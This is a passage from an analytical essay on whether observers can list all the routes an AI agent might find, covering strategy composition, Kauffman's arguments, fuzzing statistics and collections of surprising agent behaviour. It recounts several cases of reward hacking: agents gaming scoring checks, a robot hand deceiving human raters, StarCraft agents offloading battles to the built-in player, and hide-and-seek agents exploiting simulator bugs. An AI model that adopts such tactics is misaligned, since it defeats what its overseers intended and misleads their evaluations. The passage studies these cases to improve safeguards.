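Bob's last objection is that the machine is now useless for the purpose he has in mind, which is protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. Alice replies that it could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that most of the work in his own field is thinking of the right theorems, so the machine would have saved perhaps a week or a month.

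He is right that narrowness limits the oracle's usefulness, but "useless" is too strong, since mathematicians would value a machine that could confirm theorems of their choice. His objection is stronger against the obvious improvement, an oracle that could also propose theorems, or outline a new AI design and prove something about it. Such an oracle would be much more useful, but people would have to read and act on what it wrote, which would give the AI many new ways to influence them.

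## Whether strategies can be combined without limit

The remaining criterion holds that a domain is rich if strategies can be combined without limit. For example, an oracle that proposed its own theorems could use each theorem it proved as a step towards the next.

An agent can combine actions in two ways. It can perform actions it already has in sequence, as every game of more than one move allows, or it can make something that then serves as a new action or tool, as a toolmaker does. Only the second way enlarges the set of available actions. Composition is open-ended if the agent can always enlarge this set further.

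### Rubik's cube

Moves on a Rubik's cube can be strung together without limit. If any twist of a face counts as one move, the player always has 18 moves to choose from, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves. But the cube has only about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so most of these sequences lead to positions that other sequences also reach.

Morley Davidson, John Dethridge, Herbert Kociemba and Tomas Rokicki showed that every position of the Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, according to MAA's *Google Helps Find Simplest Solution to Rubik's Cube* (2010). They explain on their page *God's Number is 20* that they used about 35 years of processor time donated by Google. The limit can't be lower because some positions need all 20 moves.

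Experienced Rubik's Cube players memorise sequences of twists, such as one that moves three corners and leaves everything else in place. Each sequence is a shortcut that works like an extra move. It makes the cube much easier to solve, but it doesn't reach any arrangement that single twists couldn't. Prising the pieces out with a screwdriver adds a new action, because the player can then put them back in twelve times as many arrangements as twisting can reach. Eleven-twelfths of these cannot be solved by twisting.

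### Circuits built from circuits

Shortcuts can still determine what a searcher finds in the time it has. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) had a program invent logic circuits starting from one type of component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

At each step, the program wired together up to 12 components at random and compared the results with a list of goals, such as "and", "or", and adding or comparing two numbers. If a circuit came closer to a goal than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that he chose such a restricted world because a computer could not easily judge whether a combination of papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia, did anything useful.

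Simple circuits came first. Once the program had found "or" for two inputs, it soon found versions for three, four and five. The order varied, and in some runs the program found "if *x* then *y*" before the simpler "not", then used it in many other circuits until simpler components replaced it. One circuit got two of the three output bits of a two-bit adder right, and the program later turned it into a working adder by attaching parts that corrected the third. Within 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers.

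With a shorter list of goals chosen to lead towards addition, the program built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An eight-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 different input-output tables of that size, so random wiring had essentially no chance of finding it directly. A standard design uses 72 NAND gates, but a program that already has a seven-bit adder and a full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, can build the eight-bit adder from just those two components.

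When Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the shorter list, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate goals with random input-output tables of the same size also made the complex circuits harder to reach, so the goals had to be useful.

The stepping stones that a random search needs are a poor guide to what a better searcher needs. An engineer can build a two-bit adder from three one-bit adders and one exclusive-or gate, and both parts were still among the goals.

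Arthur and Polak wrote the list of goals themselves, so only the program's designs could surprise them. They remark that even some of the simple circuits were not obvious. All of these designs were shortcuts, because anyone could have wired the same NAND gates together at the start.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation for how the number of objects grows when people or organisms make new ones by combining old ones:

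*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), summed from *i* = 2 to *M*ₜ.

Here *M*ₜ is the number of objects at step *t*, and μ is the fraction that disappears at each step. C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects from *M*ₜ, and αᵢ is the share of those choices that produce something new.

Suppose nothing disappears and α is the same for combinations of every size. Because *M* objects have 2^*M* subsets, of which one is empty and *M* contain a single object, the equation becomes

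*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + α(2^*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ − 1).

If every combination succeeds, so that α is 1, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If only one combination in ten succeeds at each step, growth is slow at first:

| Step | Objects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 11 | 75 |
| 12 | 3 × 10²¹ |

One can read the fractions loosely as averages. Lowering α lengthens the slow phase but does not prevent the explosion. Cortês and colleagues found that the number of objects passes ten billion after 85 steps if α is 0.01, and after about 7,800 steps if α is 0.0001.

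The explosion happens because each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long to arrive. Losses seldom keep the number of objects steady. With two starting objects and an α of 0.01, all the objects eventually disappear if the loss rate is above 0.005. At a rate of 0.004999, the losses only delay the explosion until step 686.

Past growth can also be a very bad guide to future growth. In a variant where objects can improve singly as well as in combination, growth is almost exactly exponential for about 200 steps, then explodes at around step 210, when there are only about 17 objects. An exponential curve fitted to the first 200 steps would match them closely but fail to predict the explosion.

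Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version of the model that includes chance. Starting from ten objects, the number of objects exploded after 242 steps on average. When they allowed objects to disappear, seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. They compared this pattern with the history of technology, from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to billions of kinds of goods now. The comparison is only qualitative, and they acknowledged that outside changes such as mass production and international trade could explain the recent rise in output.

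The equation counts objects without regard to what they do, and it puts all the difficulty of finding combinations that work into α. Its main lesson for someone making a list is that the size of a domain depends on what the agent has already made, whereas the size criterion treated it as fixed. With seven objects, an observer can check all 120 combinations. If all of them succeed, the next step has 127 objects and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ combinations to check.

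### The argument that uses cannot be listed

Some writers make the stronger claim that nobody could list all the options even with unlimited time. An early version appears in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which contrasts "tame" problems with "wicked" ones and gives ten properties of wicked problems. The sixth is that a wicked problem has no complete list of possible solutions and no well-described set of permissible operations.

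They point out that the rules of chess cover every situation that can occur, but nobody has listed the permissible ways to reduce street crime. Candidates include disarming the police and repealing the laws that define the crimes. Planners have no way to test whether they have considered every option.

This is more an observation about public policy than a proof. The difficulty arises partly because citizens disagree about what is permissible, but someone can still list what an agent might do, with or without permission, despite that disagreement.

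Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, offers an argument with explicit premises. You can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. You can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent the spear out for 5 percent of the catch. He reasons as follows:

1. The number of uses of a screwdriver is indefinite.
2. Uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order.
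3. So no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman had applied the same reasoning to biology in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). Organisms keep finding new uses for their parts, so on this view nobody can list in advance the variables that will matter to evolution.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to machines:

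1. The uses of an object depend on the user's goals, abilities and surroundings. These keep changing, so nobody can know all the uses in advance.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, but you can't deduce from this that its corner will crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm works only by deduction from the categories and rules it started with.
4. So an algorithm can recombine what its designers supplied, but it cannot discover a new use.
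5. Organisms do discover new uses. So some of what they do is not algorithmic, and artificial general intelligence is impossible for algorithms as we now understand them.

In one analogy, an algorithm's world is like a box of LEGO bricks. You can build an enormous number of things with the bricks, but the studs determine how they join. If you add sticky tape and a cutter, the pieces can have any shape and join anywhere, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

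### Listing is easier than it sounds, and less useful

Kauffman's second premise is that uses have no natural order, but they can still be listed. One way is to list all English sentences by length, and alphabetically within each length. The list will include every use that a sentence can describe, such as the rented fishing spear, along with every sentence that describes nothing useful.

The same is true of programs. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so a machine that prints them in order of length will eventually print every strategy a computer could follow. But the list does not show what the programs do, and no general method can work that out for all of them. Such a list would not count for a safeguard, because the observer who writes it must believe that each entry could work. Kauffman is probably right that no procedure lists all the uses and nothing else, but that is because "use"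 has no exact test, unlike an input-output table.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) proves that a finite system raises no difficulty in principle if its rules are fixed and known. The paper treats a description of a system as a way of sorting its detailed states into groups, where states in the same group count as the same. Ten states allow 115,975 such groupings and twenty allow about 52 trillion, but the number is always finite. A machine could therefore list every distinction that might matter, run the system until it began to repeat, and see which ones did. Palessandro adds that this may be hopeless in practice for a large system.

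An endless row of binary digits, of which only the first is visible, illustrates the infinite case. At each step, a control process copies one of the hidden digits into the visible place. To predict the next few visible digits, you need to know which hidden digits the process will copy and their values.

If the process copies the hidden digits in order, you can say now that every digit will eventually matter. But if the process carries out a general-purpose computation, deciding whether a given digit will ever matter can be as hard as deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. Nobody can then mark all the digits that will be needed, even though the candidates are easy to list.

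Ordinary observers face a milder form of this. Someone modelling a guarded door has a dictionary that contains the word "phone" and the names of all other everyday objects, but they can't learn from it which of those objects belong in the model.

### From listing to finding

Even if nobody can list the uses of an object, a machine might still find a new one, because it only has to try something and register that it worked. Layzell's genetic algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into an aerial, although it had no category for aerials. The third premise of the 2022 argument fails in that case, because the scores came from a physical device and not from deductions about it.

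Roli and colleagues discuss robots that learn by acting. A robot whose goal is to open a coconut might bump into an engine block and detect that it is hard and sharp. They argue that the robot would have no way to tell that these properties were relevant, and that if the goal takes several steps, none of which looks like progress, the robot could reach it only by luck.

They are right that searches need stepping stones, as the missing two-bit adder shows. But evolution needs them too. In Kauffman's own account, some part of a bacterium happens to have a useful effect, and natural selection keeps the bacteria that inherit it. Layzell's algorithm also made random changes and kept what scored well. If that procedure can find new uses for the parts of a bacterium, we need another reason to think it can't do so when a computer runs it.

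Their reason is that organisms have goals of their own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, which algorithms can't. This difference may be real, but a safeguard can't rely on it, because an agent can pursue a goal that somebody else supplied and still reach it by a route nobody listed, as Layzell's radio circuits did.

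A comment on LessWrong's *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* disputes another part of the case, the claim that an algorithm's actions never arise from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter replies that language models have gigabytes of weights learned in training and a long record of the current conversation, and that the phrase seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory".

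### What machines have found since 2022

The argument has turned out to be a poor forecast of what machines would discover. Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of creativity that goes beyond algorithms. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to exploring dark rooms, stumbling over the furniture in each until he found the light switch. They write that "the insight itself is not algorithmic."

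In October 2026, however, Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input. If the algorithm is not new in the relevant sense because it followed from the rules all along, then neither is Wiles's proof, which follows from axioms. Either such discoveries need the special ability that Roli and colleagues describe, and a machine has it, or mathematics was a bad example of that ability.

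Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about screwdrivers and engine blocks, because household improvisations, unlike proofs, can't be checked one step at a time. Evidence from simulated toolmaking is also limited. In *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023), an agent learned to use one tool to extend its reach horizontally and another to extend it vertically. When a reward was out of reach in both directions, the agent made a compound tool. But its designers had given it a separate variable for each kind of reach, so it was doing the sort of recombination that Roli and colleagues say algorithms can do.

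Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, restate the claim for current systems, including language models. They hold that these systems are somewhat unpredictable but not "unprestatable", whereas in the evolution of living things and in some human art the space of possibilities itself changes in ways nobody can predict.

A language model's possible outputs are fixed in advance in the sense that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes 1,000 of them must produce one of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. But those texts include almost anything a person could write at that length. An 11th-century scribe could have defined the set of all thousand-word Latin texts, which includes explanations of how to build an air conditioner, but this would not have helped the scribe think of such an explanation.

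### Why repairing a list may not complete it

The ability to combine strategies without limit does not by itself create strategies that are missing from an observer's list. Suppose an agent can bolt any two ladders together to make a longer one, and can then bolt that one to others. The agent can repeat this without limit, but every result is a longer ladder. An observer can cover them all with one entry, "it will climb up on a long ladder", and take precautions against every case at once.

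Unlisted routes also occur without this kind of composition. On the 1 × 12 Go board, Black's winning sacrifice used only moves that had been legal from the start.

Composition can explain why an observer's list of routes stays incomplete after each repair. Suppose an agent finds an unlisted route and the observer adds it to the list. If the actions are fixed and finite in number, the observer now has one fewer route to miss. But if the agent can use results as tools, the discovery may have given it a new component to combine with all the others. Simon's fourth condition fails as soon as the solver thinks of one unforeseen resource. With open-ended composition, it can fail again after the observer has allowed for that resource.

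Repeated failure alone doesn't prove that strategies are being combined. Attackers kept beating KataGo after each repair, although the rules and legal moves never changed, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through several strategies using the same basic actions. A better sign is that later strategies use earlier ones as parts. New strategies should then tend to appear in clusters after a key component, as the larger versions of "or" did in Arthur and Polak's experiment. An observer who sees such a component appear has a reason to revise the list before the next failure.

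Some limits hold however many strategies are combined. If no basic action changes a certain quantity, no tool or sequence made only of those actions changes it either. A memorised sequence of slides can't swap only the 14 and 15 in the 15-puzzle, and a chemist can't make gold from lead by adding more reactions. But tools may introduce new actions that this argument doesn't cover. People who could once only heat and mix metals made instruments, used them to make better instruments, and eventually built particle accelerators, which can turn one element into another. Chemistry still can't make gold from lead, but that limit now applies to a smaller share of what people can do.

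An observer can also restrict composition directly, by deleting at the end of each task whatever the agent has made, so that it always starts with the same tools. How much this restricts the agent depends on how quickly it can remake what was deleted. Without the intermediate circuit it needed to build on, Arthur and Polak's program made no progress in a million steps, but a competent engineer could draw that circuit in a few minutes.

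## Collections of surprising AI behaviour, and estimates of what a list misses

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a collection of 26 cases, including Move 37 and Layzell's radio circuits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) had already gathered similar stories about evolutionary algorithms. One case can show that an unlisted route exists. A collection might also show which features of a domain produce such routes most often, but only if the cases are a fair sample.

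Dharna and colleagues posted a call for stories on social media and in their professional networks. They also wrote to researchers they thought had a story, including people who had told them one over drinks at a conference. Sixteen of the accounts are new, and ten come from interviews, blog posts and published papers.

In four of the cases, agents found surprising strategies within the rules of a game. In six, they exploited a flaw in the objective. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players. In another six, agents exploited a flaw or gap in the environment. Of the other ten cases, six concern language models and similar systems, and four concern scientific research. These ten include examples of all three kinds.

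### Sorting the cases by criterion

To compare the cases with the four criteria, we can ask what the designers would have needed in order to find the route beforehand:

- **Size:** only more thought or more searching, because they knew the relevant rules.
- **Rules not fully known:** knowledge of how something in their model, such as a person or a trained network, would respond.
- **Causes left out:** a part or mechanism that was missing from their model.
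- **Composition:** a component that the agent itself had made earlier.

The ordinary rules of a game count as known here, even if the designers did not think about them. A question mark shows a doubtful case.

| Criterion | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Move 37; huge poker bets; strategies for a repeated game (?); CoastRunners; StarCraft shields; collusion between training agents (?); photographs hidden in maps (?); Pokémon flowers; walking without feet; NetHack hallucination; fusion reactor coils (?); a problem in combinatorics (?) | 12 |
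| Rules not fully known | Diplomacy (?); robot claw; GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA (?); mislabelled puzzles; fooled safety judge; wedding parties | 6 |
| Causes left out | Hide-and-seek (?); learned version of *Doom*; StarCraft handover; evolved radio; Minecraft phantom items; edited time limit (?) | 6 |
| Composition | Quantum optics (?) | 1 |
| None | Claude 3 remarking that a question looked like a test | 1 |

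The 12 cases in the first row are weaker support for size than they appear. In the StarCraft shields case, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Anyone who knew the game could have worked this out quickly. The case is better evidence that people can know the rules and still miss a simple consequence.

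In a similar case from NetHack, a dungeon game, the agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Instead it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look different at every step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked the task counted this as success. Hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack, but the check's designers had evidently not allowed for it. If we count as known only what the designers had in mind, this case, CoastRunners and Pokémon move to the third row, which leaves nine cases in each.

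In the second row, the agent usually exploited a judge. A robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the people rating it thought it had grasped the object. A language model trained to get high scores from a network that rated how positive its text was began steering every story towards a wedding party. The designers knew about the judge but did not know how it would respond to everything the agent might show it.

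The only candidate for composition comes from the physicist Mario Krenn, whose program designed quantum optics experiments from simulated laboratory parts and added each useful arrangement it found to its toolbox. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible correlated states. He expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 combined states because he assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, but the program found an experiment with ten. In its design, either crystal could produce all four photons, and the uncertainty about which one had done so gave another way to entangle them.

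Krenn's limit therefore rested on a false premise. The case is a doubtful example of composition, because he does not report whether the winning design used a stored arrangement. Even if it did, the arrangement was only a shortcut, like Arthur and Polak's circuits.

The fusion reactor case is doubtful for a different reason. A learned controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The strain, which the controller's objective left out, made the route dangerous but was not why it worked. So an observer can have a model good enough to find a route and still fail to see why it is harmful.

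### Hide-and-seek

One experiment produced surprising behaviour, some within the intended physics and some that exploited flaws in it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents each to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The arena contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

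Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. The agents received no reward for using objects, but each team's improvements gave the other a new problem to solve.

| Strategy | Total games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
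| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers climb into the forts with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes before building a fort | 458 million |

According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the researchers started with something like a list of predicted strategies, namely chasing, hiding and forts. None of the first four strategies surprised them, and they thought locking the ramps would be the last development. The researchers appeared to be right for the next 270 million games, more than twice as many as the agents had played up to then.

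Then the seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' fort. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too.

Box surfing is a different route from carrying a ramp to the fort, by the test of whether one precaution blocks both, even though an entry such as "the seekers will get over the walls" might seem to cover it. Locking the ramps stopped the seekers from carrying them to the fort but not from surfing there. Locking every box did block surfing, though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it.

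The hiders also exploited errors in the simulator. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In an earlier version with no outer boundary, the hiders had picked up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents for going too far outside it.

These routes don't all support the same criterion. Pushing a ramp through a wall depended on a fault in how the simulation handled contact between objects, and the researchers' description of the arena left that fault out. Running away forever needed only the known rules and an arena with no edge. Box surfing is harder to classify. It followed from a movement rule the researchers had chosen, but they had not pictured an agent using that rule in mid-air. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known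 the environment supported some of the strategies.

Baker and colleagues concluded that this arena allows a limited number of strategies and that agents probably won't get beyond the six. They may be right, since the agents have only a few kinds of action and object. But they had also expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and their reasons don't prove that there is no seventh.

### The StarCraft handover

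The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that gave no extra reward for partial progress. Scores rose during training, so the team thought the agents were learning to fight.

When the team looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled their units. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought the battles for them.

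All the conditions for using a hidden layer held. The agents could bring in the built-in player by moving, its fighting raised the score, and they could learn from the rising score that bringing it in helped. They did not need to understand what the built-in player was, and this strategy took much less skill than the one the researchers intended, which required several agents to coordinate their attacks. An observer who lists only clever strategies could therefore miss it.

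The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over. Because of that fix, Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an exploited environment. They say they would have called it an exploited objective if the researchers had added a penalty instead. Their categories help in deciding what to repair, but they partly describe the repair rather than the domain.

### What the collections leave out

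We cannot use the counts in the table to estimate how likely each kind of domain is to produce an unlisted route, because nobody counted the projects that produced none. Suppose 1,200 projects had fully known rules and 12 of them produced a surprise, while another 60 had important causes missing from the designers' model and 6 of them did. The first group would have twice as many surprises, but a project in the second would be ten times as likely to produce one. We could not work out these rates from a collection that contains only the 18 surprises.

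The way Dharna and colleagues gathered the cases also affects the counts. They asked especially for behaviour that people might see as unsafe, and gave reward hacking and loopholes as examples, so it isn't surprising that they received many such stories. Twelve of the 26 cases come from games, but researchers use games because they are easy to simulate and score, so we can't infer that games are richer than hospitals or banks.

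Many surprises also go unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the bug or change the experiment, and that the story rarely fits into a scientific paper. Researchers may not even notice a surprise if the score looks normal. If Foerster's team had checked only the rising scores, they could have reported the StarCraft handover as successful training.

People also usually decide afterwards that something was unexpected. Hardly any of the 26 accounts include a list that someone wrote before the agent acted. Krenn's limit of nine and the hide-and-seek team's predictions come closest, but we know about both from what the researchers said later. People may exaggerate their surprise to tell a better story, or feel that they should have seen the trick coming once they understand it.

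The collections are still good evidence that unlisted routes exist in many settings and that several kinds of algorithm can find them. Different algorithms sometimes find similar routes. The humanoid robot in the newer collection slid along on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground, and a six-legged robot in the older one turned upside down to walk without using its feet. Such repeats help in estimating how many routes remain to be found.

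### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose testers record 200 finds and sort them into kinds, and 30 of the kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be of a new kind is then 30/200, or 15 percent.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 200 finds at random. Its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 30 whose kind occurs once, so the chance of this is 30 in 200. The next find is in almost the same position relative to the 200 already recorded, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

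More formally, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that any one find is of kind *i*, and assume that the finds are independent. In *n* finds, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is

Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that a find is of a kind not seen among *n* − 1 other finds.

This is different from the share of kinds still missing, because a thousand very rare kinds might together make up only 1 percent of future finds. A related formula estimates the number of missing kinds from the number seen once (*f*₁) and the number seen twice (*f*₂). For large samples it is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If the testers had seen 30 kinds once and 15 kinds twice, they would estimate that at least 30 more were missing.

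Both estimates depend on how much detail the testers use to describe their finds. If they describe each find so precisely that no two match, all 200 are single finds, and the estimated chance that the next find will be a new kind is 100 percent. The testers therefore have to decide what counts as the same kind before they start, as the writer of a list of routes does.

They also have to keep the repeats. The estimate would be meaningless for the 26 anecdotes, because editors choose stories that differ from one another. Lists of software bugs have the same problem if their maintainers delete duplicate reports, or if developers fix each bug before anyone can find it again.

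### Estimating what software tests have missed

Software testing is a better setting for the estimate because a computer can record every attempt. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. He borrowed methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In his main example, the "species" were the different paths inputs took through the code of an image-reading library.

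| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | Expected wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 15 minutes |

After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and no crashes. An input that causes a previously unseen crash also counts as a new species, so the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new flaw. Testers previously had to rely on signs such as the time since the last discovery. In Böhme's example, a probability calculated from that time could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

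Forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would reach were mostly good, but one was badly wrong. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the library's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more, so one discovery can lead to many others. Arthur and Polak's circuits came in clusters for a similar reason. The assumption that each attempt is an independent draw with fixed probabilities fails when a search builds on what it has already found.

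Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more flaws a fuzzer finds with more computing power. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in a fixed time, the number of machines had to grow exponentially with the number of additional flaws.

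Suppose going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million reveals five new critical flaws. Under their rule, if developers fix those five and testing then expands to 250 million machines, we should expect at most five more. This is roughly because, if each remaining flaw is ten times rarer than the last, finding the next one takes ten times as many inputs. Doubling the speed still halves the wait for any particular flaw.

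Böhme and Falk simulated millions of machines by rescaling the times in their recorded tests, as if the fuzzer had generated inputs faster. They ignored the overhead of coordinating machines, which would make new flaws even harder to find. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later seven-day experiment with a similar pattern, in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

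### When a different searcher arrives

In 2026, AI systems found many flaws in heavily tested software, although these results might suggest that few were left that anyone could practically find. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a widely used encryption library that testers had fuzzed for millions of processor hours and audited for over two decades. Three of the twelve flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL itself.

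Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27. According to VentureBeat, the search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost about $20,000, and a search that found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Fuzzers had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without exposing the flaw.

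These figures have some of the same weaknesses as the anecdotes. Successful searches get more publicity than failures, and a list of finds doesn't include how many programs the models searched without result. Costs can also mislead. VentureBeat mentions $50 for a single run in the OpenBSD search, but Anthropic says this reflects hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run to pay for.

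The AI finds are consistent with Böhme and Falk's rule, which applies to running the same fuzzer with more computing power. They also do not show that the earlier estimates were wrong about fuzzers. If a fuzzer runs some code five million times independently without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure per run is below about 3 in five million for the kind of inputs that fuzzer generates. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs his fuzzer can produce, and that 100 percent of paths means all the paths the same fuzzer could find with unlimited time.

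Suppose a fuzzer has a chance *p*ᵢ of finding flaw *i* on one attempt, and another searcher has a chance *q*ᵢ. The Good-Turing formula, applied to the fuzzer's record, estimates the sum of *p*ᵢ over the flaws the fuzzer has not yet found. The other searcher's chance of finding something new depends on the sum of *q*ᵢ over those same flaws. If one of them has a *p*ᵢ of one in a trillion and a *q*ᵢ of one in five, the estimate could be close to zero even though the other searcher has at least a 20 percent chance of finding something new on its first attempt. More fuzzing would improve the estimate of the first sum but provide no information about *q*ᵢ.

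The estimate is most useful when a stronger agent only searches more, because it then makes the same kinds of attempt as before. An agent with more knowledge or better planning may make different kinds. In NetHack, earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick, so a record of their behaviour would not have included it. The agent that found it had learned from a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game, and it succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts. Its designers suspected that this guidance had led it to explore more deeply and encounter rarer parts of the game.

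Even the same agent can search differently as it learns. If someone had recorded the strategies in hide-and-seek halfway between when the hiders learned to lock the ramps and when box surfing first appeared, every known strategy would have appeared many times, so the estimated chance of a new one would have been near zero. That estimate would have been accurate for the agents at that stage, but further training changed what they tried, and box surfing became common enough for the hiders to learn a defence against it.

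Testers can learn more by using several searchers that work differently and comparing what they find. If one finds 20 flaws, another finds 30, and 10 flaws are on both lists, a simple estimate of the total is 20 × 30/10 = 60, which leaves 20 that neither has found. The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one searcher is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice some flaws are easy for both, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither searcher could ever find, even if a third would find it easily.

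## Experiments that change an agent's access or ability

The domains in a collection of cases differ in almost every way. A circuit board and a game of Go differ in size, in how well people know the rules and in what surrounds them, so when one produces a surprise, we can't tell which difference mattered. An experiment can keep the task the same and change one thing. For example, a researcher could give the same agent the same puzzle many times, with and without access to the computer's files. If the agent used an unlisted route only when it had the files, the access would explain the difference.

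Researchers can also make the agent larger or train it for longer while keeping the domain the same. This doesn't test any of the four criteria directly, but all of them are supposed to predict what a stronger agent will do, so it helps to know how extra strength changes an agent's behavior.

Most of these experiments measure reward hacking, because a program can often detect it. But designers may expect reward hacking, and in several of the experiments they deliberately provided the opportunity, so it is not always an unlisted route.

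### Larger agents with flawed objectives

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on four simulated tasks. Each task had a true score that measured what the researchers wanted, and at least one flawed score that left something out or gave it the wrong weight. The agents learned from the flawed score, and the researchers then checked how they did on the true one. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

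| Task | Actions available at each step | Flawed scores | True score fell as networks grew | Sudden change of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Any acceleration, for each controlled car | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Any dose of insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

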